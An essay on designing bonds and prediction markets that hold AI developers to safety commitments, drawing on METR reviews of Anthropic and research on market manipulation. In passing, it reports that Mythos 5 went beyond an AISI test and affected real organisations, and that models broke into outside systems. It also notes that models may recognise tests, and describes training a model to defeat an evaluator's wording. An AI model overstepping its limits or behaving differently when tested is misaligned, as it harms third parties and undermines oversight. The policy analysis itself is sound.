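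The evaluator also needs a version of the model without safeguards, to find out what it could do for someone who got past them. Testing that version is risky. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer turns on internet access by default, and a bond could require evaluators to do the same.

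The terms should also specify whose evidence counts. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had become too capable for Anthropic's tests to measure, so Anthropic based its finding about the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In its summary of that review, METR (2026) adds that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". This was probably an honest mistake, but it affected 6 percent of the sample. An evaluator that runs the tests itself doesn't have to rely on the developer to count the results correctly.

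A bond needs a deadline for the test and a later date for returning the money, because breaches can take months to surface. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed. They revealed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. The escrow agent could hold the deposit for a year after release to allow time for such discoveries. If idle money costs a developer 10 percentage points a year, as assumed earlier, the extra year would cost it $10 million.

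"Release" usually means sale to the public, but a model can be risky before that. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model the company never sells may already be helping its staff build the next one. METR (2026) prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a check at public release. For a bond on a single model, the period covered could at least start when most employees get access.

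Finally, the developer may change its policy, as Anthropic has done several times. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei has defended the February 2026 rewrite as necessary for flexibility. A bond can preserve that flexibility by containing its own definitions, so that changes to the policy don't affect what the developer owes.

The promise might then read:

> The developer will give the evaluator at least six weeks with any new or updated model that scores three or more points above its last tested model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The evaluator will choose and run the tests, with safeguards off and no internet connection. It will publish a signed report on whether the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or automate AI research. All this must happen before any customer, or more than half the developer's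 staff, can use the model. Twelve months after that first use, the escrow agent will return the deposit if the developer has shown the judge that it met these terms. Otherwise, the agent will pay the deposit to the hospital. Changes to the developer's safety policy do not affect this agreement.

This wording is over ten times as long as the original, and a lawyer would add more. It also doesn't require the developer to act on the evaluator's findings. If the evaluator reported that the model gives effective help with making nerve gas, the developer could still start selling it the next morning and get its deposit back.

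### Actions, test results and harms

The gap exists because the developer has bet only that it will take an action. It could also bet on the result of a test, or that the harm the test is meant to prevent won't occur.

| Milestone | Example | How easily a judge can check it | How closely it tracks safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action taken | An evaluator has the model for six weeks before release | Easily, from contracts and access records | Loosely, because the developer can ignore what the evaluator finds |
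| Test result | The model gives usable weapons advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Fairly easily, if the evaluator runs the test | More closely, as long as the test resembles real use |
| Harm avoided | Nobody uses the model in an attack that kills 100 people before 2030 | Easily for the attack, with difficulty for the model's part in it | Very closely in principle, but hardly at all over a few years |

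Even a simple action can be harder to check than it looks. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A judge who had asked the company during those months whether its safeguards were running would have got a sincere but wrong answer. An outsider who tried to get dangerous content out of the model might have found the gap.

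Test results are often hard to judge near the limit because of measurement error. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If the company had staked $100 million on staying below 2, all of it would have depended on a difference of 0.03. METR later used benchmark scores to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. It got a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

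A sliding scale would keep a small error from deciding the whole bet. If the developer loses nothing at 1.5, everything at 2.5, and a proportionate share in between, a reading of 1.97 costs it $47 million and a reading of 2.00 costs it $50 million. The judge would still have to choose a method of calculation. A sliding scale also doesn't help if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

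The public cares about harms, but a bet on avoiding them would do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because catastrophes are rare even when developers are careless. Suppose a careful developer runs a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless developer runs a 5 percent risk. Over three years, the careful developer has a 97 percent chance of avoiding one (0.99³), and the careless developer has an 86 percent chance (0.95³).

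An observer who at first thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless would learn almost nothing from three years without a catastrophe. The chance that the developer is careless would fall from 50 percent to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.97), or 47 percent. After ten such years it would still be 40 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 percent, a developer would need almost 300 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout, even though developers replace their models every few months.

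The incentive is weak for the same reason. With $1 billion at stake for three years, the careless developer expects to lose $143 million and the careful one $30 million. The $113 million difference is small compared with the $2 billion a careless developer saved by skipping a test in the earlier example.

Smaller incidents happen more often and so provide more information, but a judge has to decide what counts as harm and who caused it. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had affected real people during AISI's test. AISI says its investigations haven't found evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AISI, not Anthropic, had switched on the internet access. In the four other cases, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in tests that an outside partner had built. If Anthropic had bet on having no such incidents,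 it could have made a respectable argument against paying out on any of the five.

A better milestone requires the evaluator to test the model and the developer to withhold it if the result is over a limit written into the bond. This fixes the gap in the rewritten promise, and a judge can rule on it within a year. It is an if-then commitment with the vague words replaced. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer will sometimes have to hold back a model that would have done no damage.

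### Three markets on Anthropic's policy

People have already tried to write conditions like these for Manifold, a website where users bet play money called mana. The person who writes a question there normally also decides the answer. Traders argue closely over the wording even though they have little to lose.

In October 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, opened a prediction market titled *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling*. A "yes" bet would win if the security commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as they stood on 28 October 2023, led the company to delay scaling (developing more powerful systems) for at least a month. At one point, with 29 traders, the market price implied an 11 percent chance of such a delay.

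Habryka and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had to agree on the answer. If they couldn't, Habryka would go down a fixed list of five other people, moving to the next if someone didn't reply within about a day or didn't want to look into it. This is a good arrangement for a bet between people who trust each other, because it gives a critic and an insider equal say and names the substitutes in advance. But Hubinger works for the company he would be judging, and the third substitute, Holden Karnofsky, helped design its policy. Few people know enough to judge such a question, and many of them have worked with one of the developers.

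The condition itself has a weakness that no choice of judge can fix. It required Anthropic to pause *because of* its security commitments, but companies delay models for many reasons at once, and only insiders could say whether those commitments were decisive. One trader also worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5 percent.

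Another trader asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments. Habryka answered that he would rule "yes" if the new ones were more or less strictly stronger, since they would include the old ones, though presumably he would still have required a pause. If the changes were mixed, he would rule "no", reasoning that the old commitments hadn't really mattered. By that rule, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite points to "no", unless its security commitments had already delayed a model for a month.

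The other two markets concerned ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. In Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic's original definition, under which a model is ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it shows "low-level autonomous capabilities". Mowshowitz would decide the outcome by his own judgment, giving a lot of weight to Anthropic's statements. A version of the question for 2024 had stood at 13 percent.

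When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. It had found only that it could no longer rule this out. One trader bought 2,750 mana of "yes" and asked Mowshowitz to settle the market. Another, who had put 50 mana on "no", objected that the question was about what the model could do, not which precautions Anthropic took. The reply was that a model that needs ASL-3 precautions is ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works!" The market, which had 60 traders and about 18,000 mana in bets, resolved "yes" on 23 May.

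*Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had been stricter, requiring Anthropic to say so "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". Its creator at first planned to rule "yes" the next morning, but a trader quoted the same passage from the launch. The creator then agreed that this was hedging and waited until Anthropic reached a decision.

Both judges applied their own rules sensibly, but the same announcement was enough for one market and not for the other. With $100 million at stake, the losing side in either market would have brought in lawyers. A question about whether Anthropic had *activated* its ASL-3 safeguards would have avoided this dispute, because the company announced the activation the day it happened.

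### Who could judge

The developer knows the most about whether it has met a milestone, but it is the worst choice to judge that. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress that a faulty test setup, rather than bad aims, best explained its models' break-ins. Calvin noted that the company had later backed away from this claim. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. Anthropic may well have believed its first explanation, which was also the one that suited it best.

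Prediction markets often settle questions with press reports, which cost nothing. Journalists can expose a breach, as they did when xAI ignored its own limit, but they are less suited to judging close cases because they have to leave out details. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's comparison was with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covered only well-specified tasks, and METR had said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. AP's summary was reasonable for newspaper readers, but someone judging whether a milestone had been met would need those details.

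A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for income and can publish bad news. AISI reported the nine bad runs on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic published its own analysis. But AISI had set up the test that went wrong, so it would have been a poor judge of who was to blame. A government may also want its own country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or to avoid a quarrel with a large investor.

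A developer that pays its own auditor can hire someone lenient and drop anyone who isn't. Developers can do this under the White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, shouldn't hold equity in the company, and shouldn't depend on it financially. An auditor that earned half its income from one developer would fail the last requirement. The escrow agent could reduce the problem by paying the auditor a fee fixed at the start, under a contract the developer can't cancel.

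A panel is harder to capture than one person. As in commercial arbitration, the developer could name one member and its critics another, and those two could choose a third. But three part-time experts can't test a model themselves, so they would still depend on whoever gathers the evidence. It would be sensible for an evaluator to establish the facts and for the panel to decide how the bond's terms apply to them.

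If several rival developers have posted bonds that depend on each other, it would help if one evaluator had inside access to all the developers. METR has tried this on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

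METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what an outside evaluator can find out. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating.

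Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Suppose Anthropic had staked $100 million on this review. It would have got the money back if the milestone was METR agreeing that the risk was low, but lost the full amount if the milestone was METR finding the evidence adequate. The outcome would have depended on the milestone in the same way for the February report. In May, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the report. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

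A bond that depends on the quality of the evidence about risk rewards work the developer can control, while one that depends on the level of risk rewards having a weak model or being lucky. But a bond based on evidence may be impossible to win at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, so this is an evaluator's view of what evaluators can do. If Cotra is right, even a careful developer would expect to lose such a bet and would refuse to sign. Conditions about access, tests and release dates are less ambitious, but a developer can meet them.

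#### The evidence that the public didn't see

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A judge who saw only the public version would therefore have judged that monitoring too favorably.

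Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after the company's comments and altered none of its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, though it would have been strongly tempted to use its veto if $100 million had been at stake.

METR got much more access for its next assessment. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other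 developers. That is a serious reason, and arguably a safety reason, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for a lot.

The burden of proof could decide whether a developer loses its deposit. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Given that finding, Anthropic would probably lose its deposit if the bond required it to prove that the models hadn't crossed the threshold, but would keep the money if an accuser had to prove that they had.

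Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. A judge would need this check to rule on a promise like OpenAI's to give 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team. A bond could deal with this by treating a refused request as a missed milestone.

#### Whether METR is independent enough

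METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw from judging Anthropic.

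METR's published work counts against the suspicion that it is lenient with its friends. It caught the miscounted survey answer, called the August report far from adequate, and disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. However, none of these findings cost Anthropic a deposit or delayed a product, and nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if one did. Gyges is also right that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

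Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Anthropic's redactions limit how much evaluators can publish, but the panel judging a bet could still read the full evidence in confidence, and rule against a developer that refused to show it. METR (2026) worked under similar confidentiality for an earlier report on Opus 4.6, when it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and rated the redactions on four criteria.

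## When the bettor controls the outcome

Sports leagues forbid players from betting on their own matches because players can change the result. But a bet on a safety commitment works only if the bettor has that power. If a developer couldn't affect whether it met its milestone, the threat of losing its stake wouldn't change its behavior.

A developer that can meet a milestone by doing the safety work can usually also meet it without doing that work. It often runs the tests, keeps the records and employs nearly everyone who knows what happened. A judge who rules correctly on the evidence might still return the deposit to a developer that skipped the work.

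### Winning without doing the safety work

The developer could weaken the test. If it has bet that its model will give usable weapons advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, it could train the model to refuse requests worded the way the evaluator words them. The evaluator would correctly measure a very low rate, but anyone who worded the request differently would still get the advice.

A developer can hide failures just as easily, without inventing any data, by reporting only its best attempt. A model with a 30 percent chance of passing a noisy test has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

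Fixing the milestone's wording on the day of the deposit stops a developer from editing it later, but the developer can still redefine the milestone by arguing about what the words mean. OpenAI made this kind of argument when critics said it had ignored its own rule for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Deadlines tempt developers to rush. Anthropic finished one round of testing three days late. If it had bet $100 million on meeting the deadline, its staff would have had a strong reason to stop testing early.

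A stake can also draw effort away from risks that the milestone doesn't measure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post about the policy rewrite that Karnofsky led at Anthropic, describes a similar effect with no money at stake. The old policy required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, so the company put a lot of work into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable use of effort, but worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" work of making many small fixes that protect against all sorts of attacks.

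Finally, a developer or one of its employees could secretly bet that the developer will miss a commitment. An engineer who stands to win $50,000 if a security upgrade misses its deadline may only need to work slowly for a week or two. Unlike the other tricks, which make it look as if a commitment was met, this one causes the developer to miss it.

Rushing and neglect can happen without dishonesty, since people can sincerely believe that the tests they had time for were good enough. Harsher penalties for cheating won't prevent this, so whoever writes the milestone has to prevent it. Larger penalties can help deter deliberate faking, but only under certain conditions.

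### When faking is cheaper

Suppose a developer can meet a milestone honestly for $400 million, mostly in sales lost while it waits, or fake a pass for $50 million. If nobody ever re-examines a pass, a developer that cares only about money will fake it. It gets its deposit back either way, so raising the stake from $100 million to $10 billion would give it more reason to avoid an open failure but wouldn't affect its choice between honest work and faking.

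This changes if the developer can still lose its stake when someone discovers the fake later. Let *d* be the chance of discovery and *P* the total penalties, meaning the stake plus any fines and damage to the developer's reputation. Honest work is then cheaper than faking if

$400 million < $50 million + *d* × *P*.

With a 10 percent chance of discovery, *P* has to exceed $3.5 billion. The table shows what the developer does at other chances of discovery, assuming it pays the same penalties for missing the milestone openly as for getting caught.

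| Chance that someone discovers a fake | Developer misses openly if penalties are | Developer fakes a pass if penalties are | Developer does the work if penalties are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Below $50 million | Above $50 million | Never high enough |
| 10% | Below $56 million | $56 million to $3.5 billion | Above $3.5 billion |
| 50% | Below $100 million | $100 million to $700 million | Above $700 million |
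| 90% | Below $400 million | Never | Above $400 million |

A fairly large stake can therefore be worse than none. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent and the penalties come to $1 billion, the developer fakes a pass, and the public wrongly believes that the model is safe. Without penalties, the developer would have missed the milestone openly. Faking is unattractive at every stake only if the chance of discovery is at least 87.5 percent.

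A stake large enough to make a developer do the work when a milestone is possible can give it a reason to fake a pass when the milestone is impossible. For example, with penalties of $3.6 billion and a 10 percent chance of discovery, a developer that cannot reach the milestone would lose $3.6 billion by admitting failure but only $410 million, on average, by faking a pass.

A contract could avoid this by setting a smaller penalty for admitting a miss than for concealing one. Suppose the developer loses $450 million if it admits a miss and $4.5 billion if it is caught concealing one. Honest work costs $400 million, so it is still the cheapest choice when it is possible. When it isn't, admitting the miss costs $450 million and faking costs $500 million on average, so the developer admits it. A real contract would need wider margins because nobody knows the true chance of discovery. The judge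 would also have to distinguish concealment from ignorance. Anthropic didn't notice an eleven-month gap in its own classifiers, and a tenfold penalty would be harsh for a mistake like that.

### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Even without deciding to cheat, a developer's employees may convince themselves that they have passed. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old policy encouraged this. The policy would have required Anthropic to protect a model against state-backed hackers if it found that the model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

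Declaring that a model had crossed the line could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, because the evidence would be too ambiguous to persuade governments and because some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky added, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls", but wanted the pressure gone.

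GovAI accepted that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds reached. The policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't have equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on this clause, GovAI thought, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk that others already posed, even if they added a lot. GovAI preferred an open change of policy to either outcome, though it worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and would be "grading its own homework".

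One critic who replied to Karnofsky's post argued that if a burdensome promise creates pressure to misrepresent risk, people should doubt the company's ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by promising even less. Without the promise, Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous, but it can also release the model after admitting the danger. The critic expected the pressure to continue anyway, because safety and commercial success would conflict more as AI became more powerful. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was psychological, like reluctance to admit a mistake, and didn't come from executives. In Karnofsky's view, such pressure doesn't mean a company's governance has failed.

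Habryka, who had opened a Manifold market on the policy, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He had also warned them that protection against state-backed hackers wasn't achievable, so he and Karnofsky agree that this part of the policy required something Anthropic couldn't deliver. Karnofsky describes the rewrite as fixing a faulty first version, while Habryka considers it a broken promise.

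Karnofsky worked on these decisions and had little to gain by mentioning the pressure, so that part of the account is credible. Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic's decisions were reasonable is harder to accept without other evidence, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it. METR's reviews only partly support the claim, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not that the company's evidence established it. Anthropic also relied on survey answers from employees, who could have slanted them without noticing.

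The critic is right that there are other ways to relieve the pressure besides dropping the penalty. An outside evaluator, rather than the developer, could run its own tests and determine what a model can do. The evaluator loses nothing if the developer has to pause, so it has much less reason to understate the model's abilities.

Karnofsky's own solution was to choose different goals. In Karnofsky's experience, a public goal works best when it is "ambitious but achievable", just as a runner trying for a personal record will probably go faster than one trying for a world record. Resisting jailbreaks was this kind of goal for Anthropic, and Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on it. When people think a rule is unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews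 to be a sufficient penalty for missing the new goals.

The faking example supports Karnofsky's point about impossible goals, since a heavy penalty for missing one mostly produces false passes. But a developer that decides what is achievable can set itself an easy target, as many companies did with sustainability-linked bonds. An outsider with technical knowledge should help decide how hard the milestone is.

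### When several people can change the result

In a bond, only the developer has money at stake. A prediction market can have many traders, some of whom may be able to push the outcome in opposite directions. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies a market in which employees trade contracts on whether their firm will finish a project by its deadline. The employees start with different opinions, have some private information, and dislike risk. Each can also raise or lower the odds of success, at a cost that rises faster the more they change those odds.

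Optimists buy contracts on success and then help the project, while pessimists buy contracts on failure and hinder it. Much of this effort cancels out, which wastes time and money. But if two traders are equally cautious and the market price implies that the project will probably succeed, the pessimist hurts the project more than the optimist helps it. The same effort changes a probability more when that probability is near 50 percent. An effort that would raise a 50 percent chance to 55 percent would raise a 90 percent chance only to about 92 percent. When success is likely, the pessimist's estimate is closer to 50 percent, so the pessimist expects more from each hour of sabotage than the optimist expects from each hour of help.

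Suppose a developer sets up a market like this for its staff on whether they will finish some security work by June. If most of the staff are fairly confident, the model implies that the market makes them slightly less likely to finish. The size of the effect is unknown because Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure. They also assumed that traders ignore their own influence on the price, and admitted that this was perhaps unrealistic.

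Traders who control an outcome may also cooperate. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who each receive a private hint about the truth. Alice trades first, knowing how likely Bob is to trade after her. Then each casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the average of the two votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his hint. Anyone who has traded casts whichever vote pays best.

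In one version, the market pays a trader for reducing the squared gap between the price and the outcome, at, say, $400 per unit of reduction. The price starts at 0.50. Alice raises it to 0.75 and plans to vote 1. If Bob then raises it to 1 and also votes 1, the final price matches the outcome. Alice earns $75 and Bob earns $25, both paid by whoever runs the market. If Alice had raised the price to 0.80, Bob could have earned only $16 by agreeing with her, but $36 by voting 0, which makes the outcome 0.50, and moving the price back there. Alice therefore stops at 0.75, which leaves Bob just enough profit to vote 1 with her.

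Bob ignores his hint, and Alice uses hers only to guess which way Bob leans. The final price is still perfectly accurate, because the traders made the outcome match it. A market might therefore have a good record of predicting whether a developer keeps its promises partly because some of its traders control the result.

Alice trades honestly only if Bob is very likely to stay out. Under the same payment rule, if she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that his hint is 0, she sets the price at her true estimate of the outcome only when the chance that he trades is below about 5 percent. Otherwise, she colludes. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, the longer version of the work, Chakraborty and Das argue that the same two patterns appear when other people who don't trade also vote. Their example is Augur, a prediction platform whose users can bet on questions and also vote on the answers.

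A model of two people with equal power greatly simplifies the relationship between an AI company and its auditor, but its result is still a good argument for barring anyone who helps decide a milestone from trading on it. If Bob represents the auditor, even a small chance that he has a position may be enough to distort the price.

#### Payments that don't reward sabotage

A company may want forecasts from the same people who could make a project fail. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for ways to pay such forecasters that reward honesty but never make it profitable to harm the organisation. They call these payments principal-aligned, where the principal is whoever pays for the forecasts.

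Suppose a developer pays an engineer $1,000 for a forecast, minus $1,000 times the squared error. The engineer says that a security project has a 20 percent chance of success. If it fails, the error is 0.2 and the engineer gets $960. If it succeeds, the error is 0.8 and the engineer gets $360. The engineer would therefore earn $600 more by making sure that the project fails than by letting it succeed.

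A $1,000 bonus for success, paid whatever the forecast was, would stop the engineer from profiting from sabotage. The engineer would still get $960 if the project failed, but $1,360 if it succeeded. An honest forecast would still be the best one, because the bonus doesn't depend on it. But everyone who could cause the failure needs something to gain from success, and with 100 forecasters, the bonuses would cost $100,000. Shi and colleagues proved more generally that, in the worst case, the cost of a safe scheme relative to an unsafe one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

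A forfeitable bond already meets their condition, since the developer gets its money back only if it succeeds. Their work deals with people who might cause a bad outcome, but a bonus for success gives people more reason to fake a good one.

### Buying a better price

A developer could also manipulate the market price without changing the outcome. Suppose traders give it a 60 percent chance of keeping its promise. The developer spends $5 million on "yes" contracts, which raises their price from 60 to 80 cents, and newspapers report that traders trust the company. In the earlier example, being believed was worth $800 million, so this would be very cheap advertising. The contracts would also give the developer a financial reason to keep its promise, but one far too small to make it spend $400 million on safety work.

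Economists used to think that attempts to manipulate prediction markets rarely worked for long. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises the older research. In laboratory markets, traders expected manipulation and allowed for it, and attempts in real markets moved prices only briefly. In one theoretical model, a manipulator made prices more accurate, because the chance to profit by betting against the manipulator gave well-informed traders more reason to take part.

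In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on a much larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about politics, wars or AI. They chose at random whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. They had no inside knowledge, so other traders had no good reason to follow them. Each bet cost at most 200 mana, which users could at the time turn into a $2 donation to charity.

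The manipulation initially moved prices in the two targeted groups 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. This extra gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation in two months.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effect lasted partly because traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a price of 55 percent may conclude that others know something, and so not bet against it. In their simulations, the price never moved back if traders trusted it completely. Markets recovered faster if people had other information or if more people were trading. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, traders undid 47 percent of the push within a week, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, though this difference could be due to chance. In markets with more traders than the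 median, they undid 33 percent, compared with 17 percent in the others.

Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. Prices again moved partway back, perhaps faster than before, but the gap was still visible on each of the six days with complete data.

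Most of these markets were small, with an average of 27 traders in the main experiment. A market on a leading AI developer's promises could attract thousands, which would make manipulation more expensive but might not make its effects fade faster. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that other traders would need more money to reverse an expensive push and might take it more seriously as a signal, though they haven't tested this. They also made only one bet in each market, and think that someone who kept buying in varying amounts could manipulate the price more effectively.

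In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) found in a computer simulation that a rich trader with a biased opinion could move the price for a while. The price moved further when the trader held a larger share of the market's money, and the effect lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. On the real prediction market Polymarket, one Frenchman bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. He may have been trying only to make money, but a developer that wanted to look trustworthy could afford a similar bet to push up the odds that it would keep its safety commitments.

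*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies traders who gain from the price itself, for example because someone will base a decision on it. How much damage these traders do depends on whether others know about their outside interest. If everyone knew that the developer had bought the last $5 million of "yes" contracts, they could treat the higher price as advertising. Requiring developers to disclose their trades promptly would therefore reduce the damage to the price, even if they kept buying.

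### Making manipulation harder

#### Position limits

The simplest protection is a cap on how much anyone can bet. Smart and colleagues recommend considering one, at least for election markets and where a platform can enforce it. They note that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from platforms with tight caps, such as PredictIt, which limited each trader to about $3,500 per market. Some newer platforms allow millions, and in 2024 the American exchange Kalshi said it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

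A cap would make it harder for a developer to insure itself secretly against its own failure. The developer in the first section needed $20 million of "no" contracts to offset its $100 million bond. With a limit of $3,500 per account, it would need more than 5,700 accounts. But the same cap would prevent it from staking a meaningful sum on success, so its stake would have to be in a separate bond. An exchange also can't limit a private bet between a developer and a hedge fund.

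Some exchanges record trades publicly, which helps investigators. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* used the records of a market that settles on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to identify likely manipulators and measure their gains. But each account has only a pseudonym, so an investigator would still have to connect it to a developer or an employee.

#### Stakes only on success

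A developer could promise that neither it nor its staff will hold any position that pays out if it misses the milestone. This removes the motive for sabotage and is easier to explain to employees than a limit on the size of their bets. The recipient of a forfeited bond gains from failure, so it should be someone who can't cause the failure, such as a hospital, rather than the evaluator or a rival developer. Neither measure discourages faking a pass, since everyone at the company would now gain from one.

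#### Holding the money for longer

If the escrow agent keeps the deposit for longer, outsiders have more time to discover a fake. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance each year of exposing one. Over three years the chance is 27 percent, and the penalties needed to make the developer do the work fall from $3.5 billion to about $1.3 billion. Over five years the chance is 41 percent, and $855 million is enough.

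The delay doesn't make the bond cheaper, however. If the stake accounts for all the penalties and idle money costs the developer 10 percentage points a year, as before, a one-year deposit costs $350 million, a three-year deposit about $390 million and a five-year deposit about $430 million. Any of these deposits would roughly double the cost of keeping the promise honestly. Longer deposits mainly help companies that can't raise $3.5 billion at once.

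#### Random audits

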